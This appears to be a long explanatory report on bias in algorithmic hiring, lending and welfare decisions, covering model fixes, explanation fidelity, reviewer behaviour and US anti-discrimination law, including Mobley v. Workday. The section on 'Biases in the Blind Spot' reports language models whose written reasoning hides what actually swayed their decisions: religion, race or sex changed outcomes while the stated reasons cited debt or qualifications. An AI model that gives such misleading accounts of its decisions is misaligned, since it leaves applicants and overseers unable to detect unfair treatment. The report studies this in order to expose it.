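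Small changes to the prompt had effects an employer could hardly have predicted. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Removing names did not remove the bias either. Karvonen and Marks added alumni group memberships to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. A university also indicates other things, such as prestige, but an edit aimed only at race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was a large part of it.

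The edit works on the lists of numbers with which a model represents text as it processes it. Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short artificial texts about Black and White people and averaged these numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every representation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

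v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In this formula, v is the original representation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint. The rest of the representation does not change.

With the edit, gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, including in the test with universities. The side effects were small for most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 points for the smallest model. In settings that were already unbiased, the edit changed average interview rates by at most 1.8 points.

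This method leaves the characteristic out more thoroughly, but the developer needs examples labelled by race and sex to find the directions. It also requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers applied it only to the open models, and an employer that rents a commercial model could not use it. The tests covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and generally left out detailed job descriptions. They measured whether the model treated matching candidates alike, but not whether it chose the people who would do the job best.

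### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested a corrected model on real welfare applications. The system, Smart Check, was meant to select applications that needed investigation for possible fraud. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes how it calculated a risk score from municipal records on income, assets, family composition, earlier claims and similar matters. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data which applications had required further investigation, and an employee checked the ones it selected. A record that an application required investigation can be wrong if staff looked harder at some groups than at others.

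Early tests showed ethnic bias, and the city corrected the model. It also chose an explainable type of model and consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, found that the system was still biased in the pilot and no more effective than the city's case workers. Officials then ended the project.

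The bias in the pilot apparently differed from the one the city had corrected. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that some biases remained, including one against women. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post from The Digital Speaker and a weaker source, adds that the model at first wrongly singled out migrants and men, then Dutch nationals and women after the city reweighted the data.

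Reweighting can go wrong like this because its weights are set to balance the groups in past cases. That balance can fail if new applicants differ from earlier ones or if the correction was slightly too strong. The pilot cannot show whether leaving out nationality and sex with no correction would have worked better, because the city did not run both versions on the same new applications and check the results against independent investigations.

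### How to test a given system

The hiring example shows why such a comparison needs a better standard than the old labels. All 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the cutoff is 0.6.

| Model | Agrees with the managers | Correct by a fair work test | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 65% | 50% | 500 from B |
| Leaves the group out, keeps the neighbourhood | 62% | 50% | 450 from B, 50 from A |
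| Averages the group out | 65% | 100% | None |

The three models look similar when judged against the managers' decisions, but they differ when judged against the work test. By that measure, leaving the group out changed who was wrongly rejected but did not reduce how many people were.

An organisation would therefore have to train its model with and without the characteristic and compare each version's predictions with an outcome that the suspected bias did not affect. It needs this outcome for people the model would reject as well as for those it would accept. An employer could give a work test to a random sample of all applicants, and a welfare office could investigate a random sample of applications as thoroughly as the ones its model selects.

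The organisation can then compare outcomes for people with the same score. If one group does better than another, the model underrates the first group. The organisation can also check whether each input predicts the outcome equally well in every group, as Zink and colleagues did with family history. If an input predicts the outcome well for one group but poorly for another, that is a reason to use the characteristic, provided the outcome is reliable.

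If there is no independent outcome to check against, comparing the two versions can show how many people each would select from each group, but not which version is right. If the records are accurate but conditions are unequal, as in the lending example, both versions may predict repayment well and still leave a gap between groups, and more testing will not settle whether the lender should accept that gap.

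The samples have to be fairly large. With 200 people from each group, the margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, and halving it requires 800 from each. A small employer may need years to test that many people from a minority group and may have replaced the model by then.

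## Do explanations reveal the bias, and do people act on it?

An organisation that cannot test outcomes on large samples can still produce an explanation of every decision. A lender or employer might show these explanations to the staff who review a model's recommendations, hoping they will notice and correct bias. This works only if the explanations accurately reflect how the model makes decisions and the staff respond to them well. Experiments have found problems with both.

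### Explanations that fit some groups worse than others

Some methods explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. LIME, for instance, builds a small imitation around each person's data. Fidelity measures how well the imitation matches the original, for example as the share of people for whom both make the same prediction. Average fidelity can hide differences between groups. If two-thirds of the people are men, and the imitation matches the model's predictions for 95% of the men and 80% of the women, its overall fidelity is 90%.

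Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured these differences on four datasets covering incomes in the US census, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained a simple model (a logistic regression) and a neural network, then explained both with four methods.

LIME imitated the simple models about equally well for every group, with average gaps in fidelity of at most 2.4 percentage points. The gaps were much larger for some of the neural networks. Fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women on the census data. On the law school data, the racial group with the lowest fidelity, out of five, was 21.4 points below the average. With two other methods, which build a single imitation for everybody, the group with the lowest fidelity was up to 13.5 points below the average.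 Overall fidelity was still above 85% in every case.

The disadvantaged group did not always get the worst explanations. On the census data, explanation fidelity for one sex was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below fidelity for the other sex. Those two gaps are possible only if the sex with the lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gaps when it could use all the model's inputs, because its attributions then add up to the model's exact score. When the researchers limited SHAP to some of the inputs, gaps appeared, and LIME's gaps also grew. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test refusal letters, but a letter that gives only four reasons shortens an explanation in a similar way.

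They also prove that an imitation misstates the gap between two groups' results by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose a model passes 60% of men and 40% of women. If the imitation makes no mistakes about men but wrongly passes another 10% of women, its pass rates are 60% and 50%, and an auditor who studies only the imitation will think the gap is half its real size. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of women, the errors cancel and the gap is correct, but a fifth of the women get an explanation of a decision the model did not make.

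The census results resemble the case where errors cancel out. The average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, although fidelity differed by 20.6 points. An auditor could therefore have used LIME to estimate the gap between men and women fairly well, but many men would have received unreliable explanations.

Attempts to close the fidelity gaps had mixed results. Giving more weight to the cases LIME got wrong reduced its gaps for three of the four neural networks, but balancing the groups in the data for another method mostly did not help. Proxies seem to be part of the cause, since the gaps fell to 0.6 points or less when the researchers cut the intensive care data to ten inputs that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex.

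These gaps are unintentional, but a company can also present explanations that make a biased model look fair. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists this risk as "fairwashing".

### Influences missing from written reasoning

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning can also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated way to search for influences that the reasoning leaves out.

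They applied it to three tasks. In the first, a model read one of 1,336 résumés and a job description, then decided whether to interview the candidate. In the other two, it accepted or rejected 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced.

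The search begins with 30 varied applications from one task. A second language model reads them and suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's sex, religion or style of writing. It doesn't see the tested model's answers. For each factor, it writes instructions for adding the factor to an application and for removing it, producing two versions that should differ only in that factor. Another check removed the 42% of suggested factors whose two versions differed in other ways.

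The tested model then decides on both versions of many applications. Suppose it reads 1,000 résumés in a male and a female version. It gives both versions the same answer in 910 cases, accepts only the female version in 60 and accepts only the male version in 30. The effect is 3 percentage points in favour of women. McNemar's test uses only the 90 cases where the answers differ:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

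If sex made no difference, the probability of an imbalance at least this large would be about 0.0016. When many factors are tested, some will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide that threshold by the number of factors. With 20 factors, the threshold would be 0.0025, and this result would still be statistically significant.

Finally, another language model reads the reasoning in the cases where the answers differed. If more than 30% of these texts cite the factor as a consideration, the search drops that factor. The remaining factors change decisions, but the reasoning mostly leaves them out.

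The table shows the effects of sex and race or ethnicity that the search found. Each effect is the difference in acceptance rates between the two versions.

| Task | Models favouring women | Effect, in points | Models favouring minority applicants | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
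| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

None of the effects favoured men or the majority group. Karvonen and Marks found larger effects in the same direction with the same résumés. All the résumés were for a software engineering job, so the results may differ for jobs such as nursing.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the refusal by saying that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the approval by saying that a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion as a reason. Across all 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

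A refused applicant could not have learned this from the letter, because debt is an ordinary reason for refusing a loan. Even someone with both versions of one application could not be sure, since a model's answers can also change at random.

The search also found that three models approved loan applicants with good English 2.1 to 4.8 points more often, and that two of them also favoured a formal tone. Weak English can be a proxy for being an immigrant. The same two models favoured minority applicants for university places, so an auditor who changed only names might conclude that the models helped minorities and miss the language penalty, which falls on some of the same people.

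Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by secretly instructing one model to be biased. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly ignored all the biases that the model was told to state openly. However, it can only find factors that the second language model suggests, and it counts a factor as disclosed even if the reasoning describes it as irrelevant. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background in loan decisions but described it as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, this statement would mislead a reader more than not mentioning the background at all.

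Training a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as a related model without that training, though the biases differed.

### Noticing bias and correcting it

An accurate explanation helps only if someone acts on it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who work with a biased model notice and correct the bias. They took about 14,000 real loans from the American lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented sex, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to rate women lower.

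The researchers recruited 350 participants online in the United States and asked them to predict whether applicants would repay on time. Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions, and later another ten. Some participants saw each applicant's sex. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and for this group the model penalised women's colleges, which served as a proxy for sex. Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw a chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the model's prediction.

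After the first ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model was biased. It had approved women at about two-thirds of the rate for men, below the 80% that US authorities use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which ones had mostly female students.

The table shows the main results, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes. The last column gives the change in the ratio of women's approval rate to men's, where a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

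| What participants received | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Women approved | Men approved | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, with sex shown | −0.89* | −13 points* | −4 points | −0.13* |
| Explanations, with university shown | +0.11 | −7 points* | 0 | −0.10* |
| Then told of the bias, with sex shown | −0.01 | +8 points* | +2 points | +0.09 |
| Then told of the bias, with university shown | −0.43* | +7 points* | 0 | +0.10* |
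| Then told of the bias and the women's colleges | −0.66* | +10 points* | −3 points | +0.16* |

When the chart included sex, participants noticed the unfairness but still approved fewer women than people who had no chart. When it included the university, they also approved fewer women, but did not notice anything wrong. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions, and participants' comments fit this. People without a chart judged universities by their own impressions, while some who had one wrote that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

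Telling participants about the bias helped those who also had explanations. Among those without explanations, being told about the bias had no significant effect on its own. Learning which colleges were women's colleges made them rate the model as less fair, but it did not significantly change the balance between women and men in their approvals. People given both explanations and warnings still treated women no better, relative to men, than people given neither, and the warnings mainly undid the harm that the explanations had caused. One participant wrote after the warning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

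Two features of the design limit these results. Everyone heard about the bias before the second round, so some of the change could have come from practice. Explanations also made participants slightly more accurate, by 4 points when the chart included sex and 2 points when it included the university. This happened only because the invented women really had repaid less often, so participants who followed the bias were more likely to be right. If the records had been false, as in the hiring example, the same behaviour would have made participants less accurate.

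Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used a task where the right answer was known. They asked 600 people, also recruited online, to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Each biography came with a model's recommendation, and participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The model was wrong about six people, always in line with gender stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

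A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw the biographies with job-relevant words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words that indicate a person's sex, such as pronouns, "husband" or "wife". The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies. The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so the recommendations were identical, including the errors, and only the explanations differed.

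Participants who saw gendered words rated the model as less fair and overrode it more often than those who saw job-related words. Gallaga reports a difference in overrides of 4.5 percentage points in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas. But the extra overrides were no more likely to be right. Participants mainly changed decisions that fitted a stereotype, for instance by labelling more women as professors, whether or not the model had been wrong about them.

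This made the errors more equal between the sexes without reducing their number. The model classified three of the four women professors as teachers but none of the three men professors, a gap of 75 points. Suppose a participant changes two women from teacher to professor, and one is really a professor but the other is a teacher. This fixes one error and adds another, so accuracy stays the same. But now only two of the four women professors are classified as teachers, so the gap falls to 50 points. The gap in the opposite error, classifying teachers as professors, falls from 75 points to 42.

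Participants who saw job-related words highlighted followed the stereotypes more closely than people who saw no explanation, and the gaps widened. Both models made the same biased recommendations, so participants were responding to how suspicious the highlighted words looked. The written reasoning that Arcuschin and colleagues studied also gives relevant reasons for a biased decision, so it may affect recruiters in the same way, although neither experiment tested this.

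### Choosing not to see the explanation

Participants in both experiments had no choice about seeing explanations, but a loan officer at work might be able to skip them. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied this choice in an experiment with real $10,000 loans from a private US lender.

Participants acted as loan officers for two real borrowers. An AI had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Chan (2025) preregistered a plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, for 2,500 participants to approve either both loans or only one. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the results, *Explanations on Mute*, instead describes one $10,000 loan to allocate between the two borrowers. In either version, participants could override the AI by treating the borrowers equally.

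Chan varied how participants were paid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, reports that participants in half the design received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while those in the other half earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group therefore had a reason to prefer the safest borrower. Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself.

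Some explanations, based on SHAP, showed that the borrower's race and sex had raised the predicted risk. According to Altiorem, participants who saw this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI. That is a 40.6% increase, which implies that the override rate rose from about 18% to about 26%. So most participants still followed the AI after learning that it penalised a borrower for being non-White or female.

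In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's ratings of borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see explanations. Compared with people on a fixed bonus, those whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. That difference was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to the possibility of checking for unfairness. Chan calls this "willful ignorance". Participants who did not know why the AI preferred one borrower could follow its advice, and earn the bonus, with a clearer conscience.

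To rule out other reasons for skipping an explanation, such as saving time, Chan ran a version that replaced the borrowers' race and sex with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The difference between the two payment groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to cover only financial factors. People paid according to repayment were therefore avoiding explanations specifically because they might reveal discrimination.

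Other participants disapproved of this. When they could pay a little to reduce someone's bonus, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex mattered. Customers might react the same way to a company that, for legal reasons, avoids testing its model.

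Chan's second experiment found that people can undervalue explanations even when fairness is not at stake. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid, and they could buy an explanation of why the AI had rated that borrower high-risk. The reason might have been a two-year gap in employment. Chan then told some of them that the borrower had spent those years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more useful, because if the AI had penalised the gap, its rating was probably too harsh. But participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. After a short tutorial on how to combine the two pieces of information, they offered 23.7% more.

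### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on how people respond when an explanation reveals the use of a protected characteristic. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study approved fewer women after seeing such an explanation, while participants in the studies by Schoeffer and colleagues and by Chan overrode the model more often, usually in favor of the group it had rated lower.

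Part of the difference arises because Goyal and colleagues compared people who had a chart with people who had none. The chart showed the effect of sex alongside those of five other inputs, and any of those five could give people a reason to agree with a refusal. One participant who agreed with a prediction of late payment noted that most of the other factors also supported it. Discounting the bias this way is sound if the other inputs together are enough for a refusal, but for some of the women whom participants turned down, they were not.

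The tasks also differed. Someone who reads a biography can form an opinion about the person's job without the model's help. It is much harder to tell from a loan amount, an occupation and a state of residence whether a stranger will repay, so Goyal and colleagues' participants had less basis for questioning the model's prediction. They also judged applicants one at a time, whereas Chan's participants saw two borrowers at once and could override the AI by treating them equally. None of the researchers varied these features within a single experiment, so it is uncertain which matters most.

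Studies more consistently find that people miss bias when an explanation shows a proxy or another innocent-looking reason. Goyal and colleagues' participants did not recognise women's colleges as a proxy for gender until someone told them, and Schoeffer and colleagues' participants trusted explanations that showed job-related words, even when these accompanied stereotyped errors. A hiring manager who reads "neighbourhood: −0.12" would probably miss the bias too, unless the company added that 90% of the applicants from the south belong to group B.

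Explanations also did not make people better at identifying which individual recommendations were wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this most directly. In Chan's loan experiment, overriding the AI meant rejecting its advice about which borrower was more profitable. That may be fairer, but it does not show that the AI had misjudged the risk. Overriding also did not deprive another borrower of a loan if participants could approve both. An employer with a fixed number of places has to turn someone else down, so reviewers may be less willing to override a model there.

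### What a field test would need

All three research teams recruited members of the public online. Real loan officers and recruiters have training, habits and targets to meet, and they may see hundreds of explanations a month. Experience might help them recognise proxies, or the repetition might lead them to stop reading. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that expertise is not enough. Explanations may have led the evaluators to worse decisions than recommendations alone did. The study did not concern protected characteristics.

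A lender could run a field test by randomly assigning applications to three sets of reviewers. The first would see only the model's recommendation, the second would also see an explanation, and the third would see both, plus figures on how each input is distributed between groups. The third set would test whether Goyal and colleagues' result for disclosures holds in a workplace. Some reviewers should have to open the explanation and others should be free to skip it, because Chan's results suggest that optional explanations will go unread where they matter most. The lender would also need to record how reviewers' pay depends on the outcome.

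The lender would need roughly 450 decisions in each arm of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overrides from 18% to 26%. It would need more if each reviewer made many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Comparing the effect between groups of applicants would take several times as many decisions.

The lender should first check that the explanations are equally faithful for every group, or it could blame reviewers for errors caused by bad explanations. It would then have to find out which overrides were right, which again means lending to a random sample of applicants whom both the model and the reviewer would have refused.

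## Which corrections the law allows in the United States and Europe

The law may limit how a company can correct bias it has found in its model. Under US law, the company can generally measure a gap between groups, but it takes a legal risk if it uses race or sex to close the gap. In Europe, even measuring the gap is difficult, because data protection law restricts the ethnicity and health records the company would need.

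### The steps of a US disparate-impact claim

*Griggs* required employers to show that their tests and other requirements were related to the job. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made claims against such requirements harder to win by leaving the burden of proof with the workers throughout the case. In 1991 Congress moved much of that burden back to employers and wrote the steps of a claim into Title VII.

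*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), a ruling in the Workday case discussed below, requires the worker to first show a significant gap that disadvantages a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between them. In the hiring example, the model that uses the neighbourhood passes 90% of A and 10% of B, so B's pass rate is 11% of A's, far below the 80% rule of thumb. The worker would normally have to say which part of the hiring process caused the gap. But if nobody can separate the parts for analysis, the 1991 amendments let the worker challenge the whole process, which could help against a model in which thousands of inputs interact.

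The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Predicting the label accurately is not enough if the label is wrong. The hiring company's model predicts fairly well whom the managers would have hired, but the company would need evidence that people from the north do the job better, and in fact they do not do it better.

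Even if the employer proves this, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. These are often easier to find for models than for exams. A developer can train many versions of a model with different inputs or random starting points, and versions that predict about equally well may produce different gaps between groups.

The statute does not make clear how hard an employer must look for an alternative. The word "refuses" suggests that someone must first propose one, but usually only the employer and its supplier have the data to find it. On that reading, an employer is safer if it never compares models. The opposite reading creates a duty to search that Congress did not spell out, and leaves unclear how many models the employer must compare. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion, only alternatives that work equally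 well and cost no more would count.

### Testing for gaps and adjusting scores

Title VII lets an employer compare pass rates by race and sex, and the 1978 federal guidelines call for employers to keep the records needed to do so. An employer that makes the comparison risks producing evidence against itself.

US law most clearly forbids separate cutoffs for different groups. In the 1980s the US Employment Service ranked people who took its aptitude test against others of the same race, so a Black applicant could get a higher percentile than a white applicant who gave the same answers. Congress ended this in 1991 by barring employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban does not cover age or disability, and disability law may require an employer to change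 a test, for example by allowing extra time.

It is less certain that a model's score for a CV counts as an employment test. An employer would gain little by arguing that it doesn't, because using race to choose between two applicants with the same score is disparate treatment either way.

The employer also cannot make up for a biased screening model by favouring the disadvantaged group later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's promotion exam. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and failing the exam had ruled them out for promotion.

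### Changing the data or the training

The safest change to the data is to replace a false label with a better measurement. If the hiring company gives all its past applicants the same work test and uses the results as labels, it applies one standard to everyone. More members of B will pass, but only because they did well on the test.

Reweighing, which uses group membership to decide how much each old record counts, is harder to defend. A supporter can argue that an applicant's own group does not affect their score, but an applicant from group A who loses a place can reply that the company chose the weights to change the racial balance. Under another 1991 amendment, an employment practice is unlawful if race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. How this applies to training data is unsettled.

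Corrections that use the characteristic only in training raise the same question. They also expose the employer to claims from the people they were meant to help. In experiments by Lipton and colleagues, models corrected this way rejected some women because their other details resembled men's. A woman rejected for this reason could argue that the rule discriminated against her based on sex, and the gain to women as a group would not be a defense.

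Averaging out the group is easier to defend, since two applicants who differ only in their group get the same score. An opponent could still object that the developer needed everyone's race to build the model. That objection would also apply to much ordinary testing, so a court that accepted it would leave employers with few ways to find a proxy.

US law has also allowed some open preferences under voluntary affirmative action plans. In 1979 the Supreme Court approved a plan that reserved half the places in a factory training programme for Black workers, and in 1987 it let a county transport agency consider sex as one factor in a promotion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) explains that such plans had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored, and could remedy discrimination or address imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. The EEOC withdrew its guidance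 on them on June 30, 2026. The two rulings remain in force, but an employer that relied on them now would lack the agency's support.

### Choosing a model before anyone has applied

An employer that compares several models and picks one with a smaller racial gap has considered race. The main question is whether this choice resembles what New Haven did in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, when the city discarded a promotion exam because of its results.

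On New Haven's lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, the ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The Supreme Court agreed that this gap was enough to start a disparate-impact claim. But the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would lose such a claim, which meant evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

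The best support for treating model selection differently comes from the *Ricci* majority, which wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers a fair opportunity to people of every race. The New Haven firefighters had studied for months and knew that they had passed, but nobody has earned anything from a model that is still in development, and once the company deploys it, every applicant faces the same one. The structure of Title VII also supports this distinction, because an employer cannot adopt a less discriminatory alternative without finding out which option has the smaller gap.

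The comparison with exam design has limits. An exam designer predicts how people will do, but a model developer can score thousands of past applicants and see the results by race before choosing a model. That is closer to trying out several marking schemes on finished papers. In *Ricci*, the city's defenders suggested giving the oral part of the exam more weight than the written part, and the Court replied that changing the weights after the exam could well have broken the ban on altering scores by race. Developers also retrain models regularly, so a company may choose next month's model because of this month's results.

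The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully used race in admissions adds to the uncertainty. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, but it could therefore no longer use the race-aware rankings that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated in 2018. The decision interprets the Constitution and a law covering institutions that receive federal money, not Title VII. The universities also considered each applicant's race, which a company choosing between two race-blind models does not do.

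Opponents of such choices rely on the Court's warning that universities may not achieve indirectly what they may not do directly. Lower courts have not generally applied this warning to neutral rules. A selective public high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school, partly to increase diversity. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, although two justices wanted to take it. Declining a case does not endorse the result.

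Choosing a model before deployment is probably lawful if the employer can justify its choice without referring to race, for example because the chosen model predicts work-test results at least as well as the alternatives. The legal risk grows if the employer accepts lower accuracy to reach a numerical target. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that Title VII requires the same proof from members of majority and minority groups, so white or male applicants who sue face no extra requirement.

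### Mobley v. Workday

Most employers buy their hiring software, which raises the question of who is liable if it discriminates. Workday supplies such software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 of his applications through its platform failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

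The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* allege a form of historical bias. According to the court text on Midpage, they claim that one tool could detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. Workday disputes the claims and told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring. It added, in a statement in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), that its technology uses only qualifications and not protected traits. That statement does not rule out proxies, because the hiring company could also truthfully say that its model does not use group membership.

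In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. US discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the complaint alleged that employers had handed part of a traditional hiring function to Workday, whose tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. Lin contrasted Workday with a company that makes spreadsheet software, which has no part in the decision when an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

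Lin also considered a vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. If only employers could be liable, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. Employers remain responsible for their own hiring under the ruling.

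Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew that its tools disadvantaged some groups, knowing this is not the same as intending it. The case has continued as a disparate impact case. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that disparate impact requires a strong inference of intent, the race claim might fail for the same reason, whatever the statistics showed.

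Later rulings widened the case. In 2025, Lin provisionally approved a group claim of age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an order of March 6, 2026 held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in screening, even without a finding against its customers. Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters, so applicants in other states can rely on the law too. Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment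 and recovery. She dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

In the latest ruling, the court refused to let Workday bring an early appeal against the decision on age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on July 6, 2026. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday is now trying to break up the group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of November 10, which the judge will hear on March 9, 2027. Workday argues that the disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. Applicants' declarations describe the same rejections and silence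 from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

This last point makes a high number of rejections weaker evidence that the tool is biased, but it does not show that the tool is fair. Most applicants for any job are rejected, with or without AI. If the tool were biased, the gap in rejection rates between groups would be larger where employers had switched it on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

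The plaintiffs have also failed to get Workday's bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026, that lawyer-client privilege protects the testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice, and the company had not given it to a regulator. Mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand that data from them.

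The privilege ruling makes it safer for a company to look for bias, which partly solves the incentive problem described earlier. But it gives stronger protection to tests lawyers run to give advice than to tests engineers run to improve the product. A company that wants to show a court how well it tested may have to waive the privilege. The ruling also makes rejected applicants lose access to what may be the best evidence of a gap.

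### State law and the federal retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, but states have not. Title VII leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A state can therefore require more testing or make claims easier to prove, but it cannot authorise separate cutoffs by race or sex.

The Illinois rule fits the hiring example most closely. Since January 1, 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. A worker doesn't have to prove that anyone intended that effect. The Act also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to notify people when they use AI for these decisions.

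California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, along with how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A company that never tests therefore faces a legal risk in California that it may not face under federal law, but testing does not help a company that ignores the results.

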